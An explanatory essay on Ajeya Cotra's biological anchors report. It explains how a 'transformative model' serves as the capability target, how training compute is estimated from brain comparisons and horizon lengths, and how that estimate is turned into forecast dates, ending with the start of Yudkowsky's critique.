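# The transformative model as the capability target in compute-based AI forecasts

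## Why a forecast of impact needs a capability target

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasts of when it might arrive rely heavily on trends in the price of computation, how much developers spend on it, and how much they get out of it. According to a textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, most systematic forecasting of AI projects such trends forward. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, usually called the biological anchors report because she based her estimates of the computation needed on the human brain and its evolution.

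The forecaster wants to predict when AI will change the world, but her data are about computers. To connect the two, she picks a capability target, which is a level of ability that would plausibly bring the change about. She then estimates how much computation it would take to build an AI with that ability, and uses this to estimate when one will be built.

### The impact

Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that sets off a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. He reached this definition by asking which developments in history mattered most and whether AI could match them. Other terms in use at the time describe the machine rather than its effects. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*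 (2019), "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" both imply that human-like or sufficiently general systems deserve most of the concern. Karnofsky wanted a term that covered more systems. For example, an AI that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments to test them might transform the world even if it were useless at most of what people do.

Karnofsky conceded that the definition leaves a great deal to judgement, and added a second one that an AI could satisfy by meeting any of three conditions. The first is being able to do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that goes on to drive a transition of the required size. The second is being able to perform the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016, or for over half of world wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. The third covers technology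 that is itself AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and drives the transition directly. The first two conditions describe abilities. Karnofsky thought anything meeting the second definition would quite likely meet the original one, though neither strictly implies the other.

Readers tended to imagine something smaller than he meant. Open Philanthropy later published a note attributing the confusion partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change. The note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They shifted far more after the first Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

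In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, Cotra said she took transformative AI to mean AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy would then double every two and a half years instead of about every 25.

An economy growing at a rate *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. That is about 23 years at 3%, the world average since 1900 according to Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), and 2.6 years at 30%. Over a decade, an economy that doubles every 25 years grows by about a third, while one that doubles every two and a half years becomes sixteen times as large. Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, reports Cotra's threshold as growth of roughly 20–30% a year, which is a little looser, since an economy growing at 20% takes 3.8 years to double.

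Such growth is hard to picture, so Davidson imagined some familiar changes happening ten times as fast. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes, which would have taken seven years at that speed. The world went from the first commercial mobile phone in 1983 to some 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021, which would have taken about four.

A tenfold rise in the growth rate also has a precedent. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the world economy's growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and then only a few hundred to reach 3%. Another tenfold rise would match the step that came with industrialisation. The older figures are very uncertain, as Davidson says, but they make the growth threshold a reasonable reading of "comparable to the Industrial Revolution".

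### Why computing trends don't reach it

Someone who knew how many operations a dollar would buy in each year until 2050, and how many dollars the richest developer would spend, could work out how large a program developers would be able to train in 2040. She could not work out how fast the economy would be growing, because nothing in the definition of transformative AI describes a program. Filan asked Cotra whether it was a problem that the definition left the software so unspecified, and she accepted that it was a drawback. Open Philanthropy had chosen the definition to avoid arguments over whether the AI would be one unified program or whether it could have feelings, and its staff kept more specific pictures in mind when they thought about strategy.

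Falling compute prices alone aren't enough to predict when AI will have a transformative impact. The price trend becomes useful once a forecaster specifies a model capable of having that impact and estimates how much compute it would take to train. Such a model might be built and still not have the impact, but until it is specified, there is no training cost to estimate.

Earlier forecasters used the processing power of the human brain as a rough target. Cotra mentions Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, who estimated that power in the 1990s and expected artificial general intelligence once a computer that powerful cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. Forecasts of this kind tended to give dates between 2010 and 2030. In 2016, Karnofsky concluded from a colleague's review of such work that affordable computers of that power might already exist, and that the comparison had very limited relevance to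 what AI would be able to do. A computer as powerful as a brain is no use without a program that makes it behave like one. Cotra thinks the earlier forecasters predicted dates that were too early because they underestimated the cost of finding that program.

### Training, running and counting operations

In current AI, developers find the program by training. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, explains training with photographs of cats and dogs. Developers start with a randomly set neural network and feed it a million labelled pictures. After each guess, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right answer slightly more likely next time. The finished network is the model, and running it means giving it a new picture and taking its answer, with no further adjustment.

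Training a model takes far more computation than running it on a single input. Cotra (2020) notes in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* that in a simple network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition every time the model processes an input. A hypothetical language model of this kind with 100 billion parameters would therefore perform about 200 billion operations per word. Training it on a trillion words would take about 2 × 10²³ operations, plus those needed to adjust the parameters.

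Researchers call one such arithmetic operation a FLOP, for "floating-point operation". They measure the total computation used in training in FLOP and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second, and the two are easy to confuse. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need more than six years for the 2 × 10²³ FLOP above. A thousand such machines would need a little over two days if they could share the work perfectly. Developers have to pay for the total, which is the same in both cases.

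Because these totals vary so widely, forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that training PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly one order of magnitude more than the hypothetical run. One order of magnitude is about 3.3 doublings, so if the price of computation halves every two and a half years, a fixed budget will buy ten times as much computation after a little over eight years.

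### Where requirement meets supply

A compute-based forecast has a demand side and a supply side. On the demand side the forecaster estimates *R*, the FLOP needed to train a model that meets the target with the algorithms of some base year, in Cotra's case 2020. Better algorithms shrink the requirement, so by year *t* it has fallen to *R* / *A*(*t*), where *A*(*t*) is the gain in efficiency since the base year. On the supply side she projects *P*(*t*), the FLOP a dollar buys, and *S*(*t*), the dollars someone will spend on one training run. The target comes within reach in the first year when

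*S*(*t*) × *P*(*t*) ≥ *R* / *A*(*t*).

According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, prices halve about every two and a half, and spending doubles every two years after 2025. Together, these trends close the gap between the compute developers need and the compute they can buy by one order of magnitude roughly every two and a half years. A target that requires a million times more compute than developers can buy would then take about fifteen years to reach. Cotra also assumes that the trends eventually level off, so this rate holds only for a while. Raising or lowering the target by a factor of ten shifts the date by two or three years. Without a target, *R* has no value and the inequality can't be solved for any year.

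AI projects need data and ideas as well as computation. Forecasts count computation partly for convenience, since it has a standard unit and algorithms don't. Epoch AI also points out that researchers had proposed many of the methods behind modern AI decades before they had enough computation to make them competitive. By its figures, the amount of computation in use had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012. This is decent evidence that computation has been the scarce input, but weaker evidence that it will still be the scarce one decades from now, a doubt that Epoch AI raises too.

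A usable target must be specific enough that someone can estimate the FLOP needed to reach it, and its arrival must be a fair sign that the impact is coming. These requirements are hard to meet together. Economic growth of 30% a year is itself the impact, but nobody can say how much training compute it would take. It is easier to estimate the computing power needed to match a brain, but a computer that powerful would guarantee very little impact. Cotra chose an intermediate target, a single trained model that would have the transformative effect if many copies of it were at work.

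Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report suggests that the report relies mostly on comparisons with biology, and that Cotra would probably have used the same ones under a somewhat different definition of transformative AI. If that's right, the growth threshold could change a fair amount without changing *R*.

### What the forecast was for

Cotra wrote the report as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, which has since become Coefficient Giving. Scott Alexander guessed in *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the organisation held most of the money in AI safety. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether there was a good case for at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years. Karnofsky had put the chance that high in 2016, which is why the report focuses on 2036. Cotra told Filan that if the case held up, more money would go to AI risk and less to other causes, and the funder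 could back work aimed at particular institutions and kinds of model. If transformative AI did not seem plausible within 30 years, slower investments such as work with high-school students would look better. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives her original answer as about 15% by 2036.

### From impact to a year

Cotra reached that answer through three substitutions. She replaced the impact with a model that would produce it, the model with the FLOP needed to train it, and the FLOP with the year in which some developer could afford them. She used that year as a proxy for when transformative AI would arrive.

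The last substitution is the easiest to check, because prices and spending are recorded. The middle one depends on analogies with biology, and Cotra told Filan that the resulting estimates span about 22 orders of magnitude. There is no direct evidence for the first, because nobody has yet deployed such a model and observed its effect on the economy. Davidson took explosive growth seriously, but claimed only a better than one-in-three chance that it follows if human-level AI is developed.

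*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) provides some indirect evidence by comparing a 2022 forecasting tournament with Cotra's model. The participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records at prediction. At the end, the organisers asked about the impact itself, which they defined as world output rising more than 15% above its previous peak within a year. The median superforecaster gave this a 3.75% chance by 2070. Hadshar also put the superforecasters' own predictions about prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, keeping Cotra's estimate of the training requirement, and got about 35%.

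The first substitution can't explain the whole gap. The superforecasters would probably have rejected Cotra's training requirement along with other parts of her model, and their answers were inconsistent, since they gave growth above 15% a lower chance by 2100 than by 2070. But they gave a 13% chance to artificial general intelligence by 2070, meaning AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or bring about a comparably profound transformation. That is more than three times the chance they gave to growth above 15%.

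## What the 2020 report means by a transformative model

Cotra calls her target a transformative model and defines it by what would happen if somebody trained it in 2020 and put copies of it to work. Nobody in 2020 had anything close to the computing power she thought this would take. She doesn't say how the model would work internally or set a test for it to pass.

Cotra's 2020 report and her 2021 interview with Filan together define a transformative model roughly as a single trained model that would make the economy grow ten times faster within a few years if developers trained it with 2020 methods and ran many copies of it everywhere in the world of 2020.

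### The definition clause by clause

*One trained model* means a single set of parameters, set during training. Cotra gave Filan the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, though a transformative model would be far more capable. Fifty separate programs for fifty trades wouldn't count, even if together they transformed the economy. This requirement is a stipulation. Cotra claimed only that a single model was concrete enough for her to estimate a median date, not that transformative AI would definitely take that form.

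*Many copies, used everywhere* describes a hypothetical in which everyone who could use the model does. A model could still be transformative in this sense if every government banned it on the day its developers finished it. The definition does not specify how many copies there would be or who would pay to run them.

The phrase *the methods of 2020* refers to a hypothetical case in which researchers have the algorithms and network designs of 2020, Cotra's base year, and as much computation as they need.

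The phrase *the world of 2020* fixes the economy in which the model's effect is measured. Cotra told Filan that if you dropped the model into the world today, the economy would double within a couple of years and keep accelerating. The starting point matters because a machine's effect depends on what people already have. A pocket calculator would have transformed an accounting office in 1920, but it makes little difference to an office with spreadsheets.

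Cotra expected some impressive advances in the 2030s and 2040s, before her median date for transformative AI. The first model to meet her standard may therefore add less to growth than it would have in 2020, because weaker models will already have taken over some of the work. But if she had judged each model against the economy of its own time, the ability it needed would have changed from year to year, and she would have needed more than one estimate of the training requirement.

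### Two to five years of effort

"The methods of 2020" could mean several things. If a laboratory in 2020 had suddenly received a million times more computation, its existing programs, written for much smaller machines, would probably have wasted most of it. With unlimited time, its staff might have discovered a far more efficient way to train, reducing the computation required to a figure that nobody in 2020 could estimate.

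Cotra gives the researchers of 2020 roughly two to five years to try to train the model, and calls the difficulty of doing so in that time the model's technical difficulty. A few years is long enough for a lot of engineering but too short to count on discoveries that might take decades.

The allowance of two to five years rules out some ways of reducing the computation needed for training. The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information, yet it guides the growth of a brain. If researchers could write a program that compact that unfolded into a very large model, they would have far fewer parameters to train. Cotra doubted that they could design one in the time allowed. It would need less than a millionth as many parameters as an ordinary network of the same computing power, and if such designs were easy to find, researchers would probably already be using them to save money.

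She also assumes the researchers have whatever data and simulated environments they need. Even so, she gives about a 10% chance that the model would need more computation than all animal brains have performed since the first neurons evolved. In that case, she forecasts no transformative AI this century.

Cotra told Filan that the whole analysis depends on the premise that computation plus a few years' work would be enough to develop a transformative model. If you think this premise has only a 10% chance of being true, her method can give you at most a 10% chance of transformative AI this century. Cotra thought algorithmic breakthroughs might happen, but that developers could succeed without them.

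The dates don't quite fit together if taken literally. Researchers who started in 2020 and needed three years would finish in 2023, too late for their model to double the economy by 2024. It makes more sense to read 2020 as the date that fixes the researchers' knowledge and the state of the economy, and to count the years of economic growth from when the model is ready.

### Two kinds of model that would qualify

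If developers had finished a transformative model in 2020 and it had raised economic growth tenfold, the world economy would have doubled by about 2024. Cotra thought such a model would need abilities broadly like those of either a replacement worker or an automated scientist.

The replacement worker would take over such a wide range of jobs that large parts of the economy could almost immediately start growing at a rate closer to the speed at which AI workers think. The range has to be wide because firms depend on each other. A company whose AI staff thought ten times as fast as people could finish a year's planning and paperwork in about five weeks, but it would gain little if it then had to wait months for a supplier.

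The automated scientist would do the hardest parts of science and engineering, including picking up new ideas quickly, and its inventions would drive the growth. Cotra's examples of such inventions are manufacturing with atomic precision, running a whole human brain as a computer program, highly efficient space colonisation, and artificial general intelligence in a strong sense. Because the list includes artificial general intelligence, a model could qualify without being fully general itself if it soon produced a successor that was.

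The automated scientist would have to speed up this research by much more than ten times, since people would need to be using the new technology within a couple of years. With a tenfold speed-up, twenty years of research would take two. If atomically precise manufacturing was fifty years away in 2020, researchers would have needed a 25-fold speed-up to develop it by 2022, and building the factories would have taken more time.

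Many useful models would meet neither description. Cotra thought developers could use methods very similar to existing ones to automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work people do. She had in mind short, repetitive tasks, such as answering customer service calls, booking appointments, finding citations, and gluing or folding things in factories. To handle the calls, a developer could train a language model on text from the internet, fine-tune it on transcripts of real calls, and then keep improving it with customers' ratings.

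Such a model could be used widely and still not be transformative. If machines took over 5% of all work and the people who had done it moved to equally productive jobs, output would see a one-time rise of about 5%. An economy growing at 30% a year grows that much in about ten weeks. Cotra points out that technology has already automated most of the work people did in 1500, which was mainly farming, though this took centuries.

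### Why the model would have to learn like a person

Cotra infers that either kind of model would probably have to learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as a human does. The replacement worker would stand in for almost any employee, and employees learn on the job. The automated scientist would have to work in a complex field with very little help, because human researchers couldn't keep up with the model.

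AI systems in 2020 learned far less efficiently than people do. Professional players of the computer game StarCraft generally train for a few years, whereas DeepMind's AlphaStar needed the equivalent of 400,000 years of play. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet Cotra judged the model much less useful than a human in virtually every job that relies on language.

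The procedure that automatically adjusts a network's parameters had been used for decades without becoming dramatically more data-efficient. Cotra thought researchers were unlikely to design a replacement that learned as efficiently as people. She guessed that they would instead use the existing procedure to train a model that develops its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning. This could make training require much more computation, since it may take a long stretch of experience to tell whether one model learns better than another.

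In July 2020 Cotra knew of no strong demonstration of a model learning something that would take a person several minutes to learn, such as how to play a new video game. She estimated that training a model to pick up new games as quickly as people do would cost about $200 million. Nobody had much reason to spend that on video games, so the lack of a demonstration didn't show that meta-learning was impossible.

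For the automated scientist, the inference is fairly strong. If people still do the work that used to take a tenth of a research project's time, and the rest of the project has to wait for them, the project can't go more than ten times faster, however quick the model is. For a project to go much faster than that, people must do very little of the work, so the model has to interpret new results by itself. Those results can't have been in its training data, and if experiments are slow or expensive, it will have few of them to learn from.

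For the replacement worker, the inference depends partly on how people organise work. Cotra imagines a model that takes over jobs roughly as they stand, and therefore has to learn as employees do. But employers can also rearrange the work to suit the machine. Farmers, for example, changed how they farmed to suit combine harvesters, which took over most of the harvest without being able to learn.

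The learning requirement comes from the deadline as much as from the size of the impact. Cotra's model has only a few years to double the economy, and rearranging work is slow, so a firm in a hurry would rather have a substitute that fits the jobs it already has.

A model that needs a lot of experience to learn a job could still learn it quickly if its copies pooled their experience. A million copies doing the same job for one day would collect over 2,700 years of experience. Developers would have to keep training the model on that experience, which doesn't fit well with the idea of a single finished model. Pooling might work well for bookkeeping, but it wouldn't help with a task that only one firm has, so human-like learning efficiency matters most where experience is scarce.

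The learning requirement is Cotra's best guess about what the definition implies. She wrote that people might find ways to make up for a model's weaknesses and still get enough economic value from the model for it to count as transformative, so a model without the required learning ability could still meet the definition.

### The virtual human

Cotra also compared the target, in describing it to Filan, to a virtual human, a program that could do the range of things a human worker can do remotely, about as well, quickly and cheaply as the worker could. She thought training one would be "sufficient if not quite necessary" for a transformative impact.

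A virtual worker might be sufficient because anyone with the hardware could copy it, whereas training a human worker takes decades. The remote workforce could therefore grow as fast as the supply of computers. The description includes a low price, which matters because there would be very little demand for a virtual worker that cost a thousand times a normal salary.

A transformative model doesn't have to match people at everything, because its impact depends on what all its copies add to the economy, and they could add a great deal even with gaps in their abilities. Cotra told Filan that such a model might be superhuman at things people are bad at and weaker elsewhere, and that it could be somewhat less capable than a person overall. Her report gives the example of venture capital, where much of an investor's job is learning about a new company and deciding whether to invest. Cotra suggests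 that a model that was superhuman at this could be very valuable to human investors even if it couldn't keep up a professional relationship for years.

She thought this leeway might reduce the computing power the model needs by about a factor of ten, before allowing for the ways human designs are less efficient than evolved ones. But she didn't think the target could be much lower. She told Filan that something far less capable than a human in many respects would not be transformative if developers trained it today.

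The virtual human is useful to the forecast only if training it takes close to the least compute that any transformative model would need. Cotra judged that it does, but did no calculation to support this. The automated scientist is a reason for doubt, because it could be useless at most jobs and still qualify as transformative, so it might take less compute to train.

### Why transformative AI could come earlier or later

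Even a perfect estimate of when developers could afford to train a transformative model might give the wrong date for transformative AI. Cotra told Filan that transformative AI could come earlier if several specialised models, perhaps with some hand-written code, could together transform the economy before anyone could train a single model to do it. An algorithmic breakthrough could also make it arrive earlier.

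Developers may get better at breaking long tasks into short ones, which take less compute to train on. Cotra thought this was more likely to work in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, because it takes infrastructure and know-how, and she admitted that a more accurate version of her forecast would include the improvement. For reasons like these, Epoch AI describes the date for training one big model as a "soft upper bound" on the date of transformative AI, since a cleverer method that relies less on brute force might produce it sooner.

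The bound is soft because developers who can afford the computation may still lack something else. Cotra's main example was data and environments, which somebody has to build before a model can learn from them how to do research.

Training also takes time. Filan gave the example of a training run of 10³⁰ operations on a computer that performs 10²⁰ a second, which would take more than 300 years. Cotra replied that developers can often process a great deal of data in parallel, so the delay might not be long. She was less sure about the runs needing the most computation, where the model has to act for a long time before anyone can tell how well it did.

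According to Epoch AI, Cotra argues that her forecast overstates the chance of transformative AI in the near term and understates it in the long term. Even if enough computation became available very soon, unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could still delay it. Over several decades, researchers will probably find ways to build it that don't rely on scaling up the methods of 2020.

Cotra told Filan that she was most confident in her median date for transformative AI, about 2050. Open Philanthropy was more interested in the chance of it arriving by 2036, and unforeseen obstacles would make her estimate of that chance too high.

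## How the target became a number of operations and a date

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra couldn't look up how much computation one takes. The human brain was the nearest thing to a working example, since it can do most of what the model would have to do. She estimated the brain's computing power, adjusted the figure for a model designed by people, and calculated how much computation it would take to train a neural network of that size.

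### From a brain to a model

The brain estimate comes from a report by Joe Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy. Cotra told Filan that most of the brain's computation seems to happen at the synapses, the junctions between neurons. A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to roughly one to ten FLOP, so the whole brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Neurons may also do some complicated computation internally. But synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, so the computation inside each neuron would have to be over a thousand times that of a synapse firing to dominate the total. Carlsmith examined several other possible sources of computation and found most of them implausible. Cotra still allowed a couple of orders of magnitude of uncertainty.

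She then took off the factor of ten she allowed for gaps in the model's abilities, and added about two orders of magnitude because human designs tend to lag behind nature's. Eyes resolve more detail than cameras and take less energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves, but they cost far more to manufacture. Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on the report, briefly compared human technologies with natural ones and found that the human ones tended to be ten to a thousand times worse in energy consumption, a range with two orders of magnitude at its middle.

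This leaves a model that performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so for a language model it is the time needed to process three or four words. A model that performed a thousand times as many FLOP per second as a brain, but also read a thousand times as fast as a person, would match the brain on this measure.

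Cotra estimated the number of parameters from the computing power. Typical networks use between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She thought a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, judging by how often synapses fire, how fast people talk and how quickly they react. These ranges imply between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra settled on about 3 × 10¹⁴, towards the low end, because models with more parameters need more training data, so developers would try to limit the number.

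### The training formula

To get from the size of the model to the cost of training it, Cotra used

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^0.8.

*F* is the model's computing power in FLOP per subjective second, and *P* is its number of parameters. *K* × *P*^0.8 is the number of data points the model needs to learn from, where *K* is a constant of about 1,700. With an exponent of 0.8, a model with twice as many parameters needs about 1.7 times as many data points. Cotra took the exponent partly from theory and partly from a 2020 study of how language models improve with size. *H*, the effective horizon length, is the length of each data point in subjective seconds. It is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

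Suppose *H* is 32 seconds. With 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, *P*^0.8 is about 3.8 × 10¹¹, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or about two per parameter. At 32 seconds each, they add up to 2 × 10¹⁶ subjective seconds, or over 600 million years of experience. The model performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in each of those seconds, so training takes about 2 × 10³² FLOP.

Cotra reports a median of about 10³¹ FLOP for horizons this short, and Epoch AI's summary gives about 10³². Both figures may be rounded from 3 × 10³¹, which is about halfway between them in orders of magnitude. That is a thousandth of the 3 × 10³⁴ median that both sources give for horizons a thousand times longer.

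The worked example is still about seven times higher than 3 × 10³¹. It uses a single central value for each symbol, but Cotra gave *F*, *P*, *K* and the exponent probability distributions and ran the formula on random draws from them. If some of the distributions are lopsided, the median result won't match the result from the central values. With this many parameters, lowering the exponent from 0.8 to 0.74 makes the answer about seven times smaller.

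Her $200 million estimate for a model that learns new video games as fast as people do comes from the same formula. She assumed a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, 3 × 10⁹ parameters and a horizon of one hour. That comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (Her printed calculation has 10¹¹ in place of the number of parameters, but her answer matches 3 × 10⁹.) The transformative model uses 100,000 times as many FLOP per subjective second and has 100,000 times as many parameters, so with the same one-hour horizon it would take a billion times as much computation to train.

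The computation needed for training grows faster than the model's computing power. A model with ten times the computing power also has ten times the parameters, so it needs about six times as much data, and training it takes about 63 times as much computation. By this arithmetic, if the model can be somewhat less capable than a person and run on a tenth of the computing power, training it takes about 1/63 as much computation. At the pace Cotra assumed for the years after 2025, that brings the date forward by four or five years.

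### How the model's abilities set the horizon

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible, depending on what the model has to learn. A language model gets feedback after every word. A StarCraft player finds out after about ten minutes whether it has won, and a student might work on a maths problem for an hour before checking the answer. In natural selection, the only feedback is whether an animal reproduces, which may take years.

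A long horizon is different from noisy feedback. If an image classifier got feedback on only a tenth of its answers, it would need many more pictures, but it could process them in parallel. A robot making coffee has to walk to the kitchen, put the pot on and wait for it to boil, one step after another, before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones, but not that their horizons would stay the same, because horizons had been getting longer. In 2015 researchers trained models on Atari games to maximize reward over roughly the next seven seconds, and by 2020 models trained on StarCraft and Dota were maximizing it over roughly the next five to ten minutes.

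Cotra expected a transformative model to learn in a human-like way, which suggests a long horizon. She thought evolution had probably produced this ability by selecting animals that learned well over generations lasting months or years, so comparing two models might take a similar amount of experience. But some valuable work comes in separate episodes. Cotra suggested that parts of law, medicine and consulting consist largely of understanding a new problem and advising on it, which has a natural horizon of hours or days.

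She divided the possibilities into three ranges:

- Short horizons run from 1 second to 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds.
- Medium horizons run from 17 minutes to 12 days, with a median of about 9 hours.
- Long horizons run from 12 days to 32 years, with a median of about a year.

The corresponding medians for training are about 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸ FLOP. At Cotra's later pace of one order of magnitude every two and a half years, getting from the lowest to the highest would take about 17 years, so the forecast depends heavily on which abilities she decides the model needs.

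Cotra saw several ways to train a model for long tasks without much training on long tasks themselves. People could reward behaviour they expect to have good results later, much as parents praise children for doing their homework. Skills learned on short problems might carry over to longer ones. The long-horizon part of a task might be simple, or the model might succeed without doing it very well. For example, a game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota bot played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

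If a model needs a mixture of short and long experience, the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. Cotra tried a simple version in which some share of the data goes to skills with one-second feedback, the same share of what's left goes to skills with ten-second feedback, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if it is 20%. She found that different intuitions about this mix explained a lot of the disagreement over dates among the people she talked to.

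Experiments could help settle the question of horizon length. Cotra told Filan that nobody had studied it directly, and suggested training a model on puzzles that take skilled people an hour and give no feedback until solved. If that took much less compute than a one-hour horizon implies, she would put a lot more weight on short horizons. The later study *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* concluded that the idea may still offer qualitative insights, but that it is quite hard to derive quantitative predictions of training compute from it. If so, the gap of seven orders of magnitude between Cotra's short and long medians rests mostly on judgement.

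### The six anchors

Each of the three horizon ranges defines one of the six "biological anchors" that give Cotra's report its name. She weighted each anchor by her probability that its estimate of the requirement is roughly right.

| Anchor | What training is assumed to take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation in a child's brain up to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
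| Short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network with feedback in seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback over years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A roughly brain-sized network with feedback in hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A roughly brain-sized network with feedback in weeks or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
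| None of these | More than the evolution anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because existing models needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. A further revision brought the median to 10²⁸ FLOP. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that our average ancestor had about as much computing power as a nematode, a worm whose nervous system she estimated at 10⁴ FLOP per second. With 10²¹ of these ancestors alive at any time for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

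Neither of these two anchors specifies the size of the model. The abilities a transformative model needs therefore affect them much less than they affect the other four, where they help determine both the computing power and the horizon.

Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the exercise, and that most of the criticism she received was about them. She favoured medium horizons because a model trained over hours or days should be able to do more valuable work than one trained over seconds. It also seemed easier to shorten a horizon of several months by two or three orders of magnitude than by five or six. When she gave all the anchors equal weight, the median stayed about the same, but the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years changed a lot.

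### Why a cheap transformative model seemed unlikely

The lifetime anchor implied a substantial chance that companies could already have afforded to train a transformative model. AlphaStar, the largest training run of 2019 by computation, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if a similar amount could buy a transformative model, some company would already have trained one, or at least a model with a massive economic impact.

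She therefore ruled out any requirement below 10²³ FLOP, left the probability of those above 10²⁷ unchanged, and reduced the probability of those in between on a sliding scale. A requirement of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, lost about half its probability. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and hardly affected the other anchors.

This argument depends on companies having known what they could buy. A model that would double the world economy in a few years is worth far more than $1 million, but a company that doubts its training run will produce one may reasonably refuse to spend $1 billion. Cotra partly allowed for this, telling Filan that somebody would almost certainly have trained the model already if it cost $1 million, but that she had no view either way if it cost $30 billion. People who expected transformative AI within about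 five years still thought she was treating markets as too efficient. She granted that she was largely, though not completely, ruling out their view in advance.

She also expected progress to be fairly gradual, with weaker but lucrative models appearing before a transformative one. She thought her dates would have been at least five years earlier, and perhaps ten, if she had put very little trust in markets and expected a sudden jump.

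### From operations to a year

Cotra then estimated the largest training run that someone would pay for in each year from 2025 to 2100. In her forecast, spending keeps doubling until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP, around 2050. She based that limit on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She assumed that developers would spend this much only if they thought they had a good chance of building an extraordinary AI system.

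She expected computation to get about a million times cheaper before prices levelled off, a fall of six orders of magnitude, half as many as in the previous 75 years. She also set a different limit on algorithmic progress for each anchor, and told Filan that she had "basically nothing to go on" in choosing these limits.

Cotra's estimate for 2020, which she considered optimistic, was about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. If the price of computation halved every two and a half years, it would be about 4,000 times cheaper by 2050, and $800 billion would buy about 3 × 10³² FLOP. If algorithms also became 4,000 times more efficient, this would be worth about 10³⁶ FLOP with the methods of 2020, which lies between the medians for medium and long horizons. This rough estimate is on the high side because it ignores any levelling off in these trends.

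Cotra gives a probability distribution for the amount of compute needed to train a transformative model. The chance that such a model is affordable in a given year is the share of that distribution at or below the amount of compute a developer could buy that year. According to Epoch AI, that chance is about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median year was 2052 or 2053, depending on the account, and Cotra rounded it to 2050.

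During the interview, Cotra changed some of the inputs in her spreadsheet. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 started at about 20%, a little higher than the 15% she gave as her own answer. With no algorithmic progress, it fell to 12%. If spending doubled every year, it rose to 25%. She also allowed for breakthroughs by reducing the probability that no anchor would be enough from 10% in 2020 to 3% in 2100. This raised the chance of transformative AI by 2100 from about 70% to about 80%, but made little difference to the chances for earlier dates.

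### Whether biology can anchor a forecast

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, thinks the comparison with biology tells us very little about dates. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) opens with an imaginary 1988 argument with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who expected AI as capable as a person by about 2010. Moravec had estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and worked out when supercomputers would match it. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, two years off his estimate, but AI as capable as a person did not follow.

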